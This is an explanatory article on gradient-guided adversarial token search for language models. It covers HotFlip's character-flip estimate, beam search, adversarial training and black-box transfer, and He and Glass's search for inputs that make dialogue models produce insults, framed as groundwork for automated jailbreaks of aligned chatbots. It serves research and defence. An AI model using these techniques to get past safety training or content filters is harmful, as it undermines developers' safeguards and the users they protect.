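# Gradient-guided token search: from HotFlip, AutoPrompt and ARCA to automated jailbreaks

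## Background: why searching for text is hard

Gradient-guided token search is a family of methods for finding text that makes a language model behave in a chosen way. The behaviour might be a wrong label on a news story, the right answer to a factual question, or a reply that a chatbot's developers trained it to refuse to give. The search starts from some string, often a meaningless one, and changes it piece by piece. Unlike plain trial and error, it uses the gradient, a quantity computed from the model that indicates which changes are worth trying. Researchers developed the main versions between 2017 and 2023, first to mislead small text classifiers and later to attack chatbots.

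Gradients are hard to use when searching for text because they suit things that vary smoothly, such as the brightness of a pixel. A word like "cat" can't be adjusted slightly, only replaced with another word.

### What a language model computes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens. Depending on the model, a token can be a character, a word or a piece of a word. The lecture slides *Tokenization* (2026) use an older definition of a token as a "basic unit" that needs no further splitting. The full set of tokens a model can use is its vocabulary. A model that uses characters may need only about a hundred tokens, while one that uses word pieces needs tens of thousands. Meta's 2023 LLaMA models, which are related to some of the target models discussed later, have 32,000.

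Neural networks work on numbers, so the model has to convert each token into a list of numbers. It starts with a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the current token and 0 everywhere else. This vector carries no information about meaning, so "cat" is as far from "kitten" as it is from "parliament". The model then multiplies the vector by a table of learned numbers called the embedding matrix. In the notation of *SemAttack* (2022), a paper on attacking text classifiers, the matrix has one column per token, so the multiplication picks out the current token's column, which is its embedding. LMU's course notes, *Introduction to Large Language Models*, describe embeddings as points in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) used a film-review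 classifier with a 10,000-word dictionary, for which a one-hot vector has 10,000 entries and an embedding has 128.

The model uses the embeddings of the text so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where the model assigns a probability of .44 to "all" and .33 to "the". To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. In the example, once "all" is added, the probability that "the" comes next is .77.

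The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the steps, so "all the" gets .44 × .77, or about .34. A search usually tries to raise the probability of one particular output, the target string, and it tracks its progress with a loss, a single number that falls as the goal gets nearer. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, use the negative logarithm of the target's probability:

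$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ denotes the $n$ input tokens, and the starred tokens are the $H$ tokens of the target string. The loss for "all the" is about 1.08. A target that the model is certain to produce has a loss of 0. When attacking a classifier, the attacker often tries to increase the loss on the correct label instead.

### What a gradient does for an image

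Computing the loss for one input takes a forward pass, which runs the model once from input to output. A backward pass then works back through the same calculation to find, for each number involved, how fast the loss would change if that number changed slightly. These rates make up the gradient. If the rate for a number is 3, raising that number by 0.01 should raise the loss by about 0.03. The rate holds only near the number's current value, so the estimate becomes less reliable the further the number moves.

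Training takes the gradient with respect to the model's weights, the learned numbers inside it, and adjusts them so that the model makes fewer mistakes. As Papernot and colleagues explain, an attacker uses the same steps but keeps the weights fixed, taking the gradient with respect to the input and adjusting the input instead.

This works very well on images. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, traces the method to two groups that found it independently in 2013. An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that makes a model go wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda. The classifier gives the altered copy a different label, although a person sees no difference between the two pictures.

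Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, got the attack down to a single step. They computed the gradient for every number in the image, kept only its sign, and moved every number by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

where $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights and $y$ the correct label. In their demonstration on GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, an $\epsilon$ of .007 changed the label. That is the size of the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

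Changes this small matter because there are so many of them. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the right direction changes the output by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so shifting each by .007 changes the output by more than a thousand times the average weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear to behave the same way, and cited the success of such a crude method as evidence. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered with a much larger step of .25, though people could still read them.

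### Why the same step fails on text

In text, the gradient with respect to a token's embedding is easy to compute, and a small step in the right direction improves the loss. But after even one step, the new list of numbers isn't the embedding of any token. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a paper on evaluating attacks on text, gives this as the reason that the image methods don't carry over directly.

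Continuous relaxation treats tokens as adjustable numbers and rounds them back to real tokens afterwards. Suppose a vocabulary has three words with two numbers each: "good" at (1.0, 0.2), "fine" at (0.6, 0.9) and "bad" at (−0.8, 0.1). A small gradient step from "good" might land at (0.91, 0.23), where the nearest word is still "good", so rounding undoes the step. A step ten times as long in the same direction lands at (0.1, 0.5), where the nearest word is "fine". The token changes, but rounding moves the point another 0.64, about two thirds of the length of the step, in a direction the gradient did not determine. *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far* (Gaiński, 2023) describes this problem in real attacks, where rounding can shift the embedding a long way and ruin the loss that the search had achieved. An early attempt at continuous relaxation on a dialogue model failed.

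Text also offers far fewer places to make a change. The image above has 150,528 numbers that can each be adjusted slightly, while a string of 20 tokens has only 20 positions, and a token can only be replaced with a different one. Zou and colleagues list the small number of positions and the difficulty of searching over discrete tokens among the reasons that automatic attacks on language models had had limited success.

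It is also unclear what counts as a small change to a sentence. For images, the distance between pixel values is a reasonable proxy for the difference people notice. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) point out that inserting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. This is a serious obstacle when the altered text must pass as the original, but it matters much less when the search can return gibberish.

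Papernot and colleagues found an early way around the rounding problem. For a given word in a film review, they computed the gradient and chose the dictionary word whose embedding differed from the current word's in the direction closest to the gradient's, so every step ended on a real word. Changing about 9 words per review, out of an average of 71, made their classifier mislabel all 2,000 reviews. The result is a little less impressive because the classifier was trained on those same reviews and got only 78% right on new ones, but it did show that a gradient could guide the choice among real words.

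### The size of the search

Without a gradient, the only option is to try strings and check the results. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^{20}$ possible strings, or about $10^{90}$. A machine that had tested a billion strings every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than $10^{27}$.

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) reports that finding the best attack on discrete inputs is NP-hard even when the classifier is convex, a mathematically simple kind. NP-hard means, roughly, that no known method solves every case without the running time becoming unmanageable as the problem grows. However, this result concerns worst cases and the best possible attack, while a search only needs a string that is good enough.

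A more modest approach is to start with one string and improve it by changing one token at a time. Each of the 20 positions has about 32,000 possible replacements, so testing every single-token change takes about 640,000 forward passes. At a thousand passes per second, that is more than ten minutes for one change, and a search may need hundreds of changes. Gradients make this approach practical because one forward and one backward pass can estimate the effect of all 640,000 swaps at once. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) brought this idea to text classifiers.

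The same difficulties arise outside the study of attacks on model behaviour. *TIGER* (2026) examines how to recover private training text from the gradients that a model's users share. Two of the obstacles it describes are converting optimised embeddings back into valid tokens and searching a space that grows with vocabulary size and text length.

### Ways of searching

Coordinate search changes one position at a time while keeping the others fixed. Given "the film was dull", the program tries replacements for "dull", chooses one, and then does the same for "film".

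A greedy search keeps only the best option it has found. If three swaps bring the loss to 2.1, 2.2 and 2.9, it keeps the string at 2.1. A beam search keeps several strings. With a beam width of 2, it keeps the strings at 2.1 and 2.2 and tries further swaps on both, in case the slightly worse one leads to a lower loss later. This takes more computation because the model has to run on every string in the beam.

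Greedy coordinate descent, which Zou and colleagues take as their ideal, combines these strategies. It tests every possible single-token swap, makes the one that lowers the loss most, and repeats. This takes too much computation to run, and even if it could be run, it could get stuck. Suppose the string contains "New York" and the loss would be far lower with "Los Angeles". Changing one token at a time means passing through "Los York" or "New Angeles". If both have a higher loss than "New York", a search that accepts only improvements won't make either swap.

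### Who can compute the gradient

A backward pass requires the model's weights. Someone running an open model on their own machine has white-box access, meaning access to the weights and gradients. Users of a commercial chatbot have black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and read outputs.

Usage varies a little. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and use "gray-box" for everything between that and black-box. Gradient-guided search needs less than full knowledge. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) sort methods by the information they use and place HotFlip under gradients and embeddings, a step short of full knowledge of the model. An attacker with only black-box access to a target can still run the search on another, open model and try the resulting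 string on the target. Any effect it has there is called transfer.

### Chat models and jailbreaks

A model trained only to predict text continues whatever it reads and doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers turn it into a chat model through instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with suitable responses. They then usually align it. In this literature, "aligned" has a narrow meaning: it describes a chat model whose training discourages harmful output. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, sum up the aim as "helpful and harmless". Developers commonly align a model by collecting human judgements of its replies and training it towards the kind that people prefer.

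A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its alignment training was supposed to prevent. People wrote the early ones by hand, typically by wrapping a request in a pretext or role-play, which took patience and some ingenuity. Automating this means searching for text, with all the difficulties above. But as Carlini and colleagues note, a jailbreak doesn't have to be stealthy, because the person sending it is the attacker, so the search can use strings that look strange.

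### The eight cases

- 2017: HotFlip, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, which swaps single characters to mislead a news classifier.
- 2018: a search for inputs that make a dialogue model insult its user.
- 2019: universal adversarial triggers, single strings meant to work on every input.
- 2020: AutoPrompt, which puts the same kind of search to use in writing helpful prompts.
- 2021 and 2023: GBDA, by Guo and colleagues, and the later PEZ, which replace tokens with adjustable numbers during the search.
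- 2023: ARCA, which searches for a prompt and its output together.
- June 2023: a test of the older searches on aligned chat models, by Carlini and colleagues.
- July 2023: the greedy coordinate gradient attack, or GCG, by Zou and colleagues, which tests swaps at every position.

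## HotFlip: choosing one character swap from the gradient

HotFlip attacks classifiers that read text one character at a time. It looks for a few characters to change in a correctly labeled news story so that the classifier mislabels it but a person can still read it. The basic edit is a flip, which replaces one character with another. In one example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, changing one letter in a story about the 100th birthday of Soweto, a South African township, changed the classifier's label from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%.

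A story of 200 characters written in an alphabet of 96 has 200 × 95, or 19,000, possible flips. HotFlip estimates the effect of all of them from one forward and one backward pass.

### The estimate for one flip

Suppose position $i$ holds the character $a$. Flipping it to $b$ moves the 1 in that position's one-hot vector from the entry for $a$ to the entry for $b$. The change in the vector, $v$, therefore has −1 at $a$, +1 at $b$ and 0 everywhere else.

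The backward pass gives a derivative for every entry of every one-hot vector, including the entries that are currently 0. The derivative for $b$ is the rate at which the loss $J$ would rise if a little of $b$ were mixed into position $i$. No real text contains a hundredth of a "b", but the model begins by multiplying the vector by the embedding matrix, and that works for any numbers. To predict the effect of the whole flip, HotFlip multiplies each derivative by the change in its entry and adds up the results. Only two entries change, so only two terms remain:

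$$\Delta J \approx \nabla_x J^{\top} v = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

If the derivative is 0.7 for $b$ and 0.2 for $a$, flipping $a$ to $b$ should raise the loss by about 0.5. HotFlip computes this linear estimate with one subtraction for each position and replacement, then picks the flip with the largest estimate.

Many later papers write the same estimate in terms of embeddings. Because the embedding is the one-hot vector times the embedding matrix, the derivative for $b$ equals the dot product of $b$'s embedding $e_b$ with the gradient for the embedding at that position. The estimate becomes

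$$\Delta J \approx (e_b - e_a)^{\top} \nabla_{e_i} J$$

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) used this form to attack translation systems in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. They note that a single matrix multiplication produces the estimates for the whole vocabulary and takes no more computation than the model's scoring of possible output words. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the formula defensively, to choose token replacements that make a model's written reasoning less useful for training a copy. One-hot gradients and embedding gradients produce the same estimate for a given swap, although *GlitchMiner* (2024), a paper on finding tokens that language models mishandle, describes them as two different bases for an estimate.

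### Where the estimate goes wrong

A flip can land far from the current point, where the gradient is no longer a reliable guide. A small made-up case shows what can happen. The current token has the embedding (0, 0), and the attacker wants to raise the loss

$$J(x, y) = 0.5x - 0.2y - 0.25y^2$$

At (0, 0) the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), because the squared term is flat there. The search has three replacements to choose from:

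| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | (0, 1) | −0.2 | −0.45 |
| d | (2, 2) | 0.6 | −0.4 |

For d, the estimate is 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, the highest of the three. The true change also includes −0.25 × 2², or −1, which brings it to −0.4. A search that chooses the swap with the highest estimate therefore picks d and lowers the loss, although b would have raised it by 0.5.

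All of the error comes from the squared term, which the gradient at (0, 0) misses. The error is 0.25 when $y$ is 1 and 1.0 when $y$ is 2, so doubling the distance quadruples it. The estimate for b is exact because the loss is linear in that direction. In a real search, the gradient alone doesn't show in which directions the loss curves. The search also favors distant tokens because the estimate grows with the length of the jump, even though it is least reliable for those tokens.

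One remedy is to consider only nearby replacements. Michel and colleagues tried limiting each word's replacements to its 10 nearest neighbours in embedding space, partly for this reason. *GlitchMiner* also searches a small local set of tokens.

On real models, the estimate is better at ranking changes than at predicting their size. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), three of HotFlip's four authors, tested it on a system that reads German, French and Czech character by character and translates them into English. They made the flip with the best estimate in every word of each German test sentence, then compared the sum of the estimates with the true rise in loss. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 means identical rankings, and the estimates varied less than the true changes. This was a fairly hard test because flips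 in a sentence can affect one another, which the sum of separate estimates ignores.

The estimated change in loss can be much smaller than the actual change. *Make Text Unlearnable* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2023) used a similar estimate to find word swaps that lower a classifier's loss, so that a model trained on the altered text learns little from it. In one case the loss fell by 0.3675, from 0.4457 to 0.0782, but the estimated drop was 0.0012, about 300 times too small. In another case the estimate was about 11 times too small. The estimates generally had the right direction. Part of the gap may come from the paper's formula, which leaves out the term for the current word.

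*ADAPT* (2026), which searches for text that strongly activates chosen parts of a language model, found much the same pattern in the version of the estimate that GCG uses. Many of the highly ranked tokens were only slightly better than expected, but a few were very good. The estimate also favoured certain common tokens and undervalued others that would have lowered the loss.

### Insertions, deletions and longer edits

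HotFlip treats an insertion as a chain of flips. To turn "cat" into "cart", it flips the third character from "t" to "r" and then flips the empty fourth position to "t". Deleting the "r" reverses these two flips. An insertion near the start of a long word takes more flips because every later character moves one place to the right.

The estimate for the whole edit is the sum of the estimates for its flips. Edits with more flips would tend to get larger totals, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the sum by $\sqrt{2N}$, where $N$ is the number of flips. This is the length of the edit's vector, which has a −1 and a +1 for each flip. In the translation paper, this normalisation made little difference.

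Fooling a classifier usually takes several edits, and the best second edit depends on the first. HotFlip handles this with a beam search. It computes the gradient for the original text $x_0$, keeps the most promising edits, applies them, and computes a new gradient for each altered text. After three edits $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, the score of the sequence is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \frac{\partial J(x_{k-1})}{\partial c_k}$$

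where $x_{k-1}$ is the text as it stood just before edit $c_k$. Each term is the linear estimate for that edit.

With a beam width of $b$ and up to $r$ edits, the search takes on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every flip exactly would take on the order of $brL|V|$ forward passes for a text of $L$ characters and an alphabet of $|V|$. For the 200-character story, with a beam width of 10 and a limit of 20 edits, the search takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, while exact testing would take about 3.84 million forward passes.

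The score adds up estimates and never includes the true loss, so errors can build up along the sequence. In their translation paper, Ebrahimi and colleagues instead rank sequences by the true loss of the altered text plus the estimate for the next edit only, which worked better. This takes little extra computation because the forward pass on each altered text already gives its true loss.

A beam still doesn't help with every combination. Madsen and colleagues point out that a search that adds changes one at a time can miss effects that need two changes together, such as a double negative. If neither change scores well alone, the search is likely to discard both in the first round.

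### The news experiment

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG News, a set of news stories divided equally among four classes: World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology. They trained a classifier on 120,000 stories. The classifier builds a representation of each word from its characters, then passes the word representations to an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence in order. It misclassified 8.27% of the 7,600 test stories.

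In its main test, HotFlip attacked a tenth of the test stories, using a beam width of 10 and changing at most 10% of the characters in each. It allowed an edit only if the resulting word was not in the vocabulary, because turning one real word into another could change what the story said.

HotFlip counted an attack as successful only if the classifier chose a wrong label with at least a given confidence. Even at a threshold of 0.9, the beam search succeeded on more than 90% of the stories. A greedy search succeeded less often, especially at high thresholds, and so did an attacker who made random character changes and checked the results. At a threshold of 0.5, HotFlip changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about 8 in a 200-character story. Around 80% of its edits were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions by two to one.

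To test whether people could still understand the altered stories, Ebrahimi and colleagues had crowd workers label 600 stories by topic, half of them altered. The classifier had labelled all 600 correctly before the changes and got every altered one wrong. The workers' median accuracy fell only from 87.49% on the clean stories to 85.71% on the altered ones. That is good evidence that the edits left the topic recognisable, though readers may still have noticed them.

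The classifier's word representations help explain why small edits were so effective. When the "c" in "local" became an "r", the nearest words in the model's internal space were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was no longer among the top five. A character-level model computes a separate representation for each misspelling, which can be close to that of an unrelated word, whereas a word-level model would map every misspelling to a single "unknown" token.

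### Training on the attack

Because HotFlip is fast, it is practical to use it during training. In adversarial training, the developer generates altered examples as training goes on and teaches the model to label them correctly. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and two alternatives:

| Training method | Error on clean stories | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.27% | 98.16% |
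| Noise added to the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| HotFlip flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

These success rates cover the full test set, with no confidence requirement. Training on HotFlip's flips gave the best results on both measures, beating embedding noise, which doesn't correspond to any real text. The attack still succeeded more than two thirds of the time, and Ebrahimi and colleagues called the remaining error unacceptable.

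HotFlip attributes the errors that remained after adversarial training to the difference between the training and test attacks. To save time, the training attack computed the gradient once and made all of its best flips together, changing 20% of the characters. Without recomputing the gradient after each flip, it couldn't find edits that work well in sequence. The test attack used the full beam search.

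The translation paper offers some support for this explanation. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a one-step attack in both training and testing, which roughly tripled the training time. They measured quality with BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a reference. The attack cut the ordinary French-to-English model's score from 37.54 to 5.36. The model trained on the attack scored 37.15 on clean text and 31.94 under attack. The task and model differ from those in the news experiment, so the comparison is only suggestive. The protection was also narrow, since this model scored only 7.78 on an extreme kind of random noise that it hadn't seen in training.

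Adversarial training also doesn't guarantee that a stronger search will fail. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) sets the stricter goal of verifying that no combination of up to $k$ insertions, deletions and replacements can change the classifier's label.

### Swapping whole words

The estimate doesn't require the tokens to be characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues also applied it to a classifier that reads whole words and labels film reviews as positive or negative. But swapping a word can change the meaning of a review. Replacing "good" with "bad" should change the label, so a classifier that changes its answer has made no mistake.

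HotFlip therefore allowed a swap only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8, meaning that the embeddings pointed in nearly the same direction. It also ruled out replacing common function words such as "the" and swapping one form of a word for another. With one or two swaps per review, it found only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. In some of them, making a mildly positive word more positive changed the label of a very negative review.

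The earlier word swaps by Papernot and colleagues had no such constraints and worked on every review. The constraints probably explain much of the difference, although the models, the data and the number of swaps also differed. Michel and colleagues measured the trade-off directly in translation. Unrestricted word swaps lowered the quality score of one French-to-English model by about 26%. Allowing only the 10 nearest neighbours reduced the drop to about 15%, but raised the similarity between the original and altered French only from about 74 to 78 out of 100. Keeping to nearby words makes the linear estimate more reliable but also removes many of the most damaging swaps.

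### Choosing what the model gets wrong

The news attack succeeds if the classifier picks any wrong label. The translation paper adds attacks that try to remove a chosen word from the translation or replace it with another. These attacks use the same flip estimate with a different loss. The search raises the loss on the chosen word to remove it, or lowers the loss on a new word to put it in the chosen word's place.

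The gradient helped most when the aim was to remove a particular word from the translation. For French sentences, this took 1.9 character changes with the gradient and 7.7 without it. The gradient also reduced the number of queries to the model from about 8,900 to 2,300, although the extra backward passes and sorting made the running times similar. When the aim was just to ruin the translation, random edits were nearly as good. Random insertions lowered the French score to 4.85, and gradient-guided ones lowered it to 4.74.

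Replacing a word was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly tried to substitute the model's second most likely word at that point. When they aimed for the 100th most likely word, they succeeded less than a tenth as often.

### Attacking without the gradient

HotFlip needs white-box access and has to repeat its search for every new text. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) addressed both problems by training a second network to imitate HotFlip. They built their own classifier for toxic comments and ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments from the classifier's training data, changing each comment until the classifier's probability for "toxic" fell below 0.15. At each step they recorded the current text, the position that HotFlip changed and the new character. The second network, DistFlip, learned to predict the position and the character from the text alone.

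DistFlip needs only one forward pass of its own for each flip, without a gradient or beam search. The best version was 39 times faster than HotFlip with a beam width of 10, but needed an average of 5.05 flips to fool the classifier, compared with HotFlip's 4.5. This version learned from a slower form of HotFlip that also ran exact checks on promising flips.

Gil and colleagues then tried the altered comments on Google's Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector to which they had only black-box access. They had DistFlip alter 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer labeled them toxic, which took an average of 5 flips per comment. Perspective's average toxicity score fell from 0.9 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments lost the "toxic" label. Some of these became "uncertain", which they defined as a score between 0.3 and 0.7, rather than "non-toxic". In a separate check with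 a slightly weaker version of DistFlip, people judged 87.6% of the altered comments toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered ones.

HotFlip's original character swaps no longer work on most language models, because these now read word pieces. Changing one letter can make the text split into different tokens, so the model has no one-hot entry for the new letter at that position. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces Charmer, an attack that doesn't use gradients. Charmer replaces each character in turn with a space, measures how much the loss changes, and keeps the most sensitive positions. It then runs the model on every possible replacement at those positions. Against BERT, a word-piece model from Google, it succeeded on 98.51% of the AG News stories attacked, with an average of 3.68 edits. The paper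 also reports that spelling correctors protect a model only if the attacker follows a strict set of rules. Relaxing one of those rules could raise the success rate from 0.96% to 98.09%.

Charmer can test every replacement at a few positions because an alphabet is small. Doing the same with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of word pieces takes far more computation, so researchers still use the gradient to narrow the choice. For example, *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses a HotFlip-style attack on whole tokens to study how GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, responds to altered text. The attack uses the linear estimate to pick 50 tokens for each position, then runs the model on those.

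## Finding inputs that make a dialogue model insult its user

HotFlip starts from a real text and looks for a small change that produces a wrong label. In *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, He and Glass (2018) instead started by writing a list of insults, threats and refusals to help, then asked whether any input would make a dialogue model output them, even if the model had learned only from polite conversations.

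Unlike the wrong labels sought by earlier attacks, which are just errors, the replies on this list are unacceptable whatever the user typed. The input also doesn't have to resemble a real message. The search has no original text whose meaning it must preserve, so the constraints that limited HotFlip's word swaps don't apply. He and Glass use the term "trigger input" for an input that works, which is the user's whole message rather than an addition to one.

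In the closest earlier work, *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) changed a few words of a text to make chosen keywords appear in a model's translation or summary. He and Glass targeted whole sentences because a keyword alone doesn't make a reply malicious. In technical support, for example, "kill" usually means stopping a program.

### The models and the target sentences

The dialogue models that He and Glass built were small by later standards. An encoder converts the user's message into vectors word by word, and a decoder generates the reply from them. In one version, the decoder receives only the encoder's last vector. In the other, it uses attention, which gives it a weighted mix of the vectors from every position.

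They trained both versions on each of three conversation datasets. Ubuntu contains chat logs in which people help each other with computer problems. Switchboard contains telephone conversations on assigned topics. OpenSubtitles contains film dialogue, which includes many insults and threats, so only Ubuntu and Switchboard test what happens after training on friendly data.

The malicious list began as 200 handwritten sentences, which He and Glass extended to 1,000 with simple variations, such as adding "oh" or "well" at the start. Many of the targets are therefore near copies of one another, so the hit rates are based on fewer than 1,000 independent cases.

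A failed search could mean that no trigger input exists or that the search missed it. To tell these apart, He and Glass made a second list of 500 normal replies that the model had already produced. For Ubuntu, these were replies to real test messages, so each one had at least one working input. A third list contained 500 random sequences of common words.

### A first attempt with adjustable numbers

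He and Glass first tried a continuous relaxation on the Ubuntu model with attention. In one experiment they adjusted the input embeddings directly. In another they adjusted the one-hot vectors, keeping every entry between 0 and 1 and adding a penalty that pushed each vector towards a single 1:

$$R^c(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left( \lVert x_t \rVert_1 - 2 \max_j x_{t(j)} \right)$$

The first term is the sum of the entries in the vector at position $t$, and the second is twice the largest entry. A one-hot vector scores 1 − 2 = −1, while a vector split evenly between two words scores 1 − 1 = 0, which is worse because the search minimises the penalty. At the end, the method chose the word with the largest entry in each vector.

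| What the search used as input | Normal replies produced | Malicious replies produced |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted embeddings | 95% | 7.2% |
| Adjusted one-hot vectors | 63.4% | 1.7% |
| The same vectors rounded to real words | 0% | 0% |

The 7.2% success rate suggested that the model could produce some malicious replies, at least when the input could be any set of numbers. But none of the successful inputs still worked after rounding, including those for normal replies, where a working input certainly existed. In the normal-reply runs, the vectors were already very close to one-hot before rounding. But the encoder carries information forward from word to word, so the small errors added up along the message until the decoder produced a different reply.

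Cheng and colleagues had the same trouble with text summarisation. When they optimised the embeddings and only then looked up the nearest words, none of the 100 attacks produced the chosen keywords. They solved this by returning to real words at every step of the search. The later relaxations GBDA and PEZ are also designed to narrow the gap between continuous values and tokens.

More recent theory supports the distinction between adjustable embeddings and real words. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that transformers, the networks behind current language models, are almost always surjective, meaning every output vector has some input that produces it. They chose embeddings that made GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a news article published years after the model was trained. However, the proof assumes control of the embeddings themselves, so it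 doesn't directly apply to prompts made of real tokens. It also shows only that an input exists, not that a search can find it in a reasonable time.

### How gibbs-enum works

After the relaxation failed, He and Glass designed a coordinate search that uses real words throughout. They named it gibbs-enum after Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that also updates one variable at a time. Gibbs-enum looks for the best value at each update, rather than drawing one at random as Gibbs sampling does.

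The loss is again the negative logarithm of the target's probability, here divided by the number of tokens in the target. The search works as follows:

1. Start with a random message.
2. Go to the first position and run a backward pass to get the gradient for every word in the vocabulary at that position.
3. Take the 100 words with the best gradient values as the candidate set.
4. Put each candidate into the message in turn and run the model to get the true loss. Whenever a candidate beats the best loss so far, keep it.
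5. Move to the next position and repeat. One pass through the whole message is a sweep.
6. Stop when a full sweep brings no improvement, or after 50 sweeps.

He and Glass ran this from 10 random starting messages and kept the best result.

For a single position, step 3 ranks words in the same order as HotFlip. HotFlip's estimate also subtracts the derivative for the current word, but that number is the same for every replacement, so leaving it out doesn't change the order. HotFlip uses the ranking to choose the edit, while gibbs-enum uses it only to choose which words to check exactly. Suppose the current loss is 5.0 and the three words with the best gradient values have true losses of 5.2, 4.6 and 4.9, in that order. Choosing by gradient alone would raise the loss to 5.2, but gibbs-enum checks all three and picks the second word, which lowers the loss to 4.6.

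The exact checks also keep the loss from rising between steps. The search can still stop at a message that no single change improves, which is one reason to try several starting messages.

With a message of 15 words and a vocabulary of 30,000, testing every replacement at every position would take 450,000 forward passes per sweep, while Gibbs-enum takes 1,500 forward passes and 15 backward passes. He and Glass varied the number of candidates and the number of starting messages on one of the Ubuntu models. Increasing either raised the success rate on normal replies at first, but the rate soon levelled off at around 60%.

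This is the first of the eight cases in which a search combines gradient ranking with exact checks to make a model produce harmful text.

### What counts as a hit

A dialogue model can generate its reply by greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable next word, or by sampling, which draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities and so makes replies more varied. He and Glass defined a hit differently for each method.

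A greedy hit means the model outputs exactly the target sentence. A sampling hit means the model gives the target at least as much probability per word as it gives, on average, to the real replies in its test data. For the Ubuntu model with attention, this threshold was about 1 in 51 per word.

An average hit requires only the average log-probability of the target's words to pass the threshold. This can be misleading, because very common words can make up for an improbable insult. If a four-token target has probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.001, the average log-probability corresponds to about 1 in 11 per token, well above the threshold. A minimum hit requires every word to pass, and here the last one fails.

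Starting from random messages, the search usually produced ungrammatical ones that no ordinary user would type. He and Glass therefore defined a stricter form of both sampling hits, in which the message must also be plausible. They trained a separate language model on the same conversations and required the trigger input to be at least as probable per word, under that model, as an average real sentence. The search for these inputs starts with a message generated by that language model and penalizes improbable wording until the message is plausible enough.

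### How often the search succeeded

These are the results for the models with attention:

| Kind of hit on the malicious list | Ubuntu | Switchboard | OpenSubtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Sampling, average | 57.7% | 20.8% | 73.5% |
| Sampling, minimum | 16.7% | 0.1% | 29.4% |
| Sampling, average, plausible input | 49.2% | 19.6% | 60.8% |
| Sampling, minimum, plausible input | 10.2% | 0% | 9.8% |

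The models without attention had similar or slightly lower rates. On Ubuntu's normal list, gibbs-enum found an input that produced the exact reply for 82.8% of the targets when the model had attention and 65% when it did not. The relaxation had found none after rounding. No search on the random list produced a hit of any kind, probably because the decoder has learned to produce grammatical sentences.

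The sampling results show that polite training data didn't keep the probability of malicious replies down. However, a sampling hit doesn't mean the model is likely to produce the insult. A three-word target plus the end-of-sentence marker makes four tokens. If each has a probability of 1 in 51, the whole reply has a probability of about 1 in 6.8 million. Most specific replies, including polite ones, are also improbable. The threshold is probably easier to meet for short sentences of common words than for real support messages, which can contain rare technical terms.

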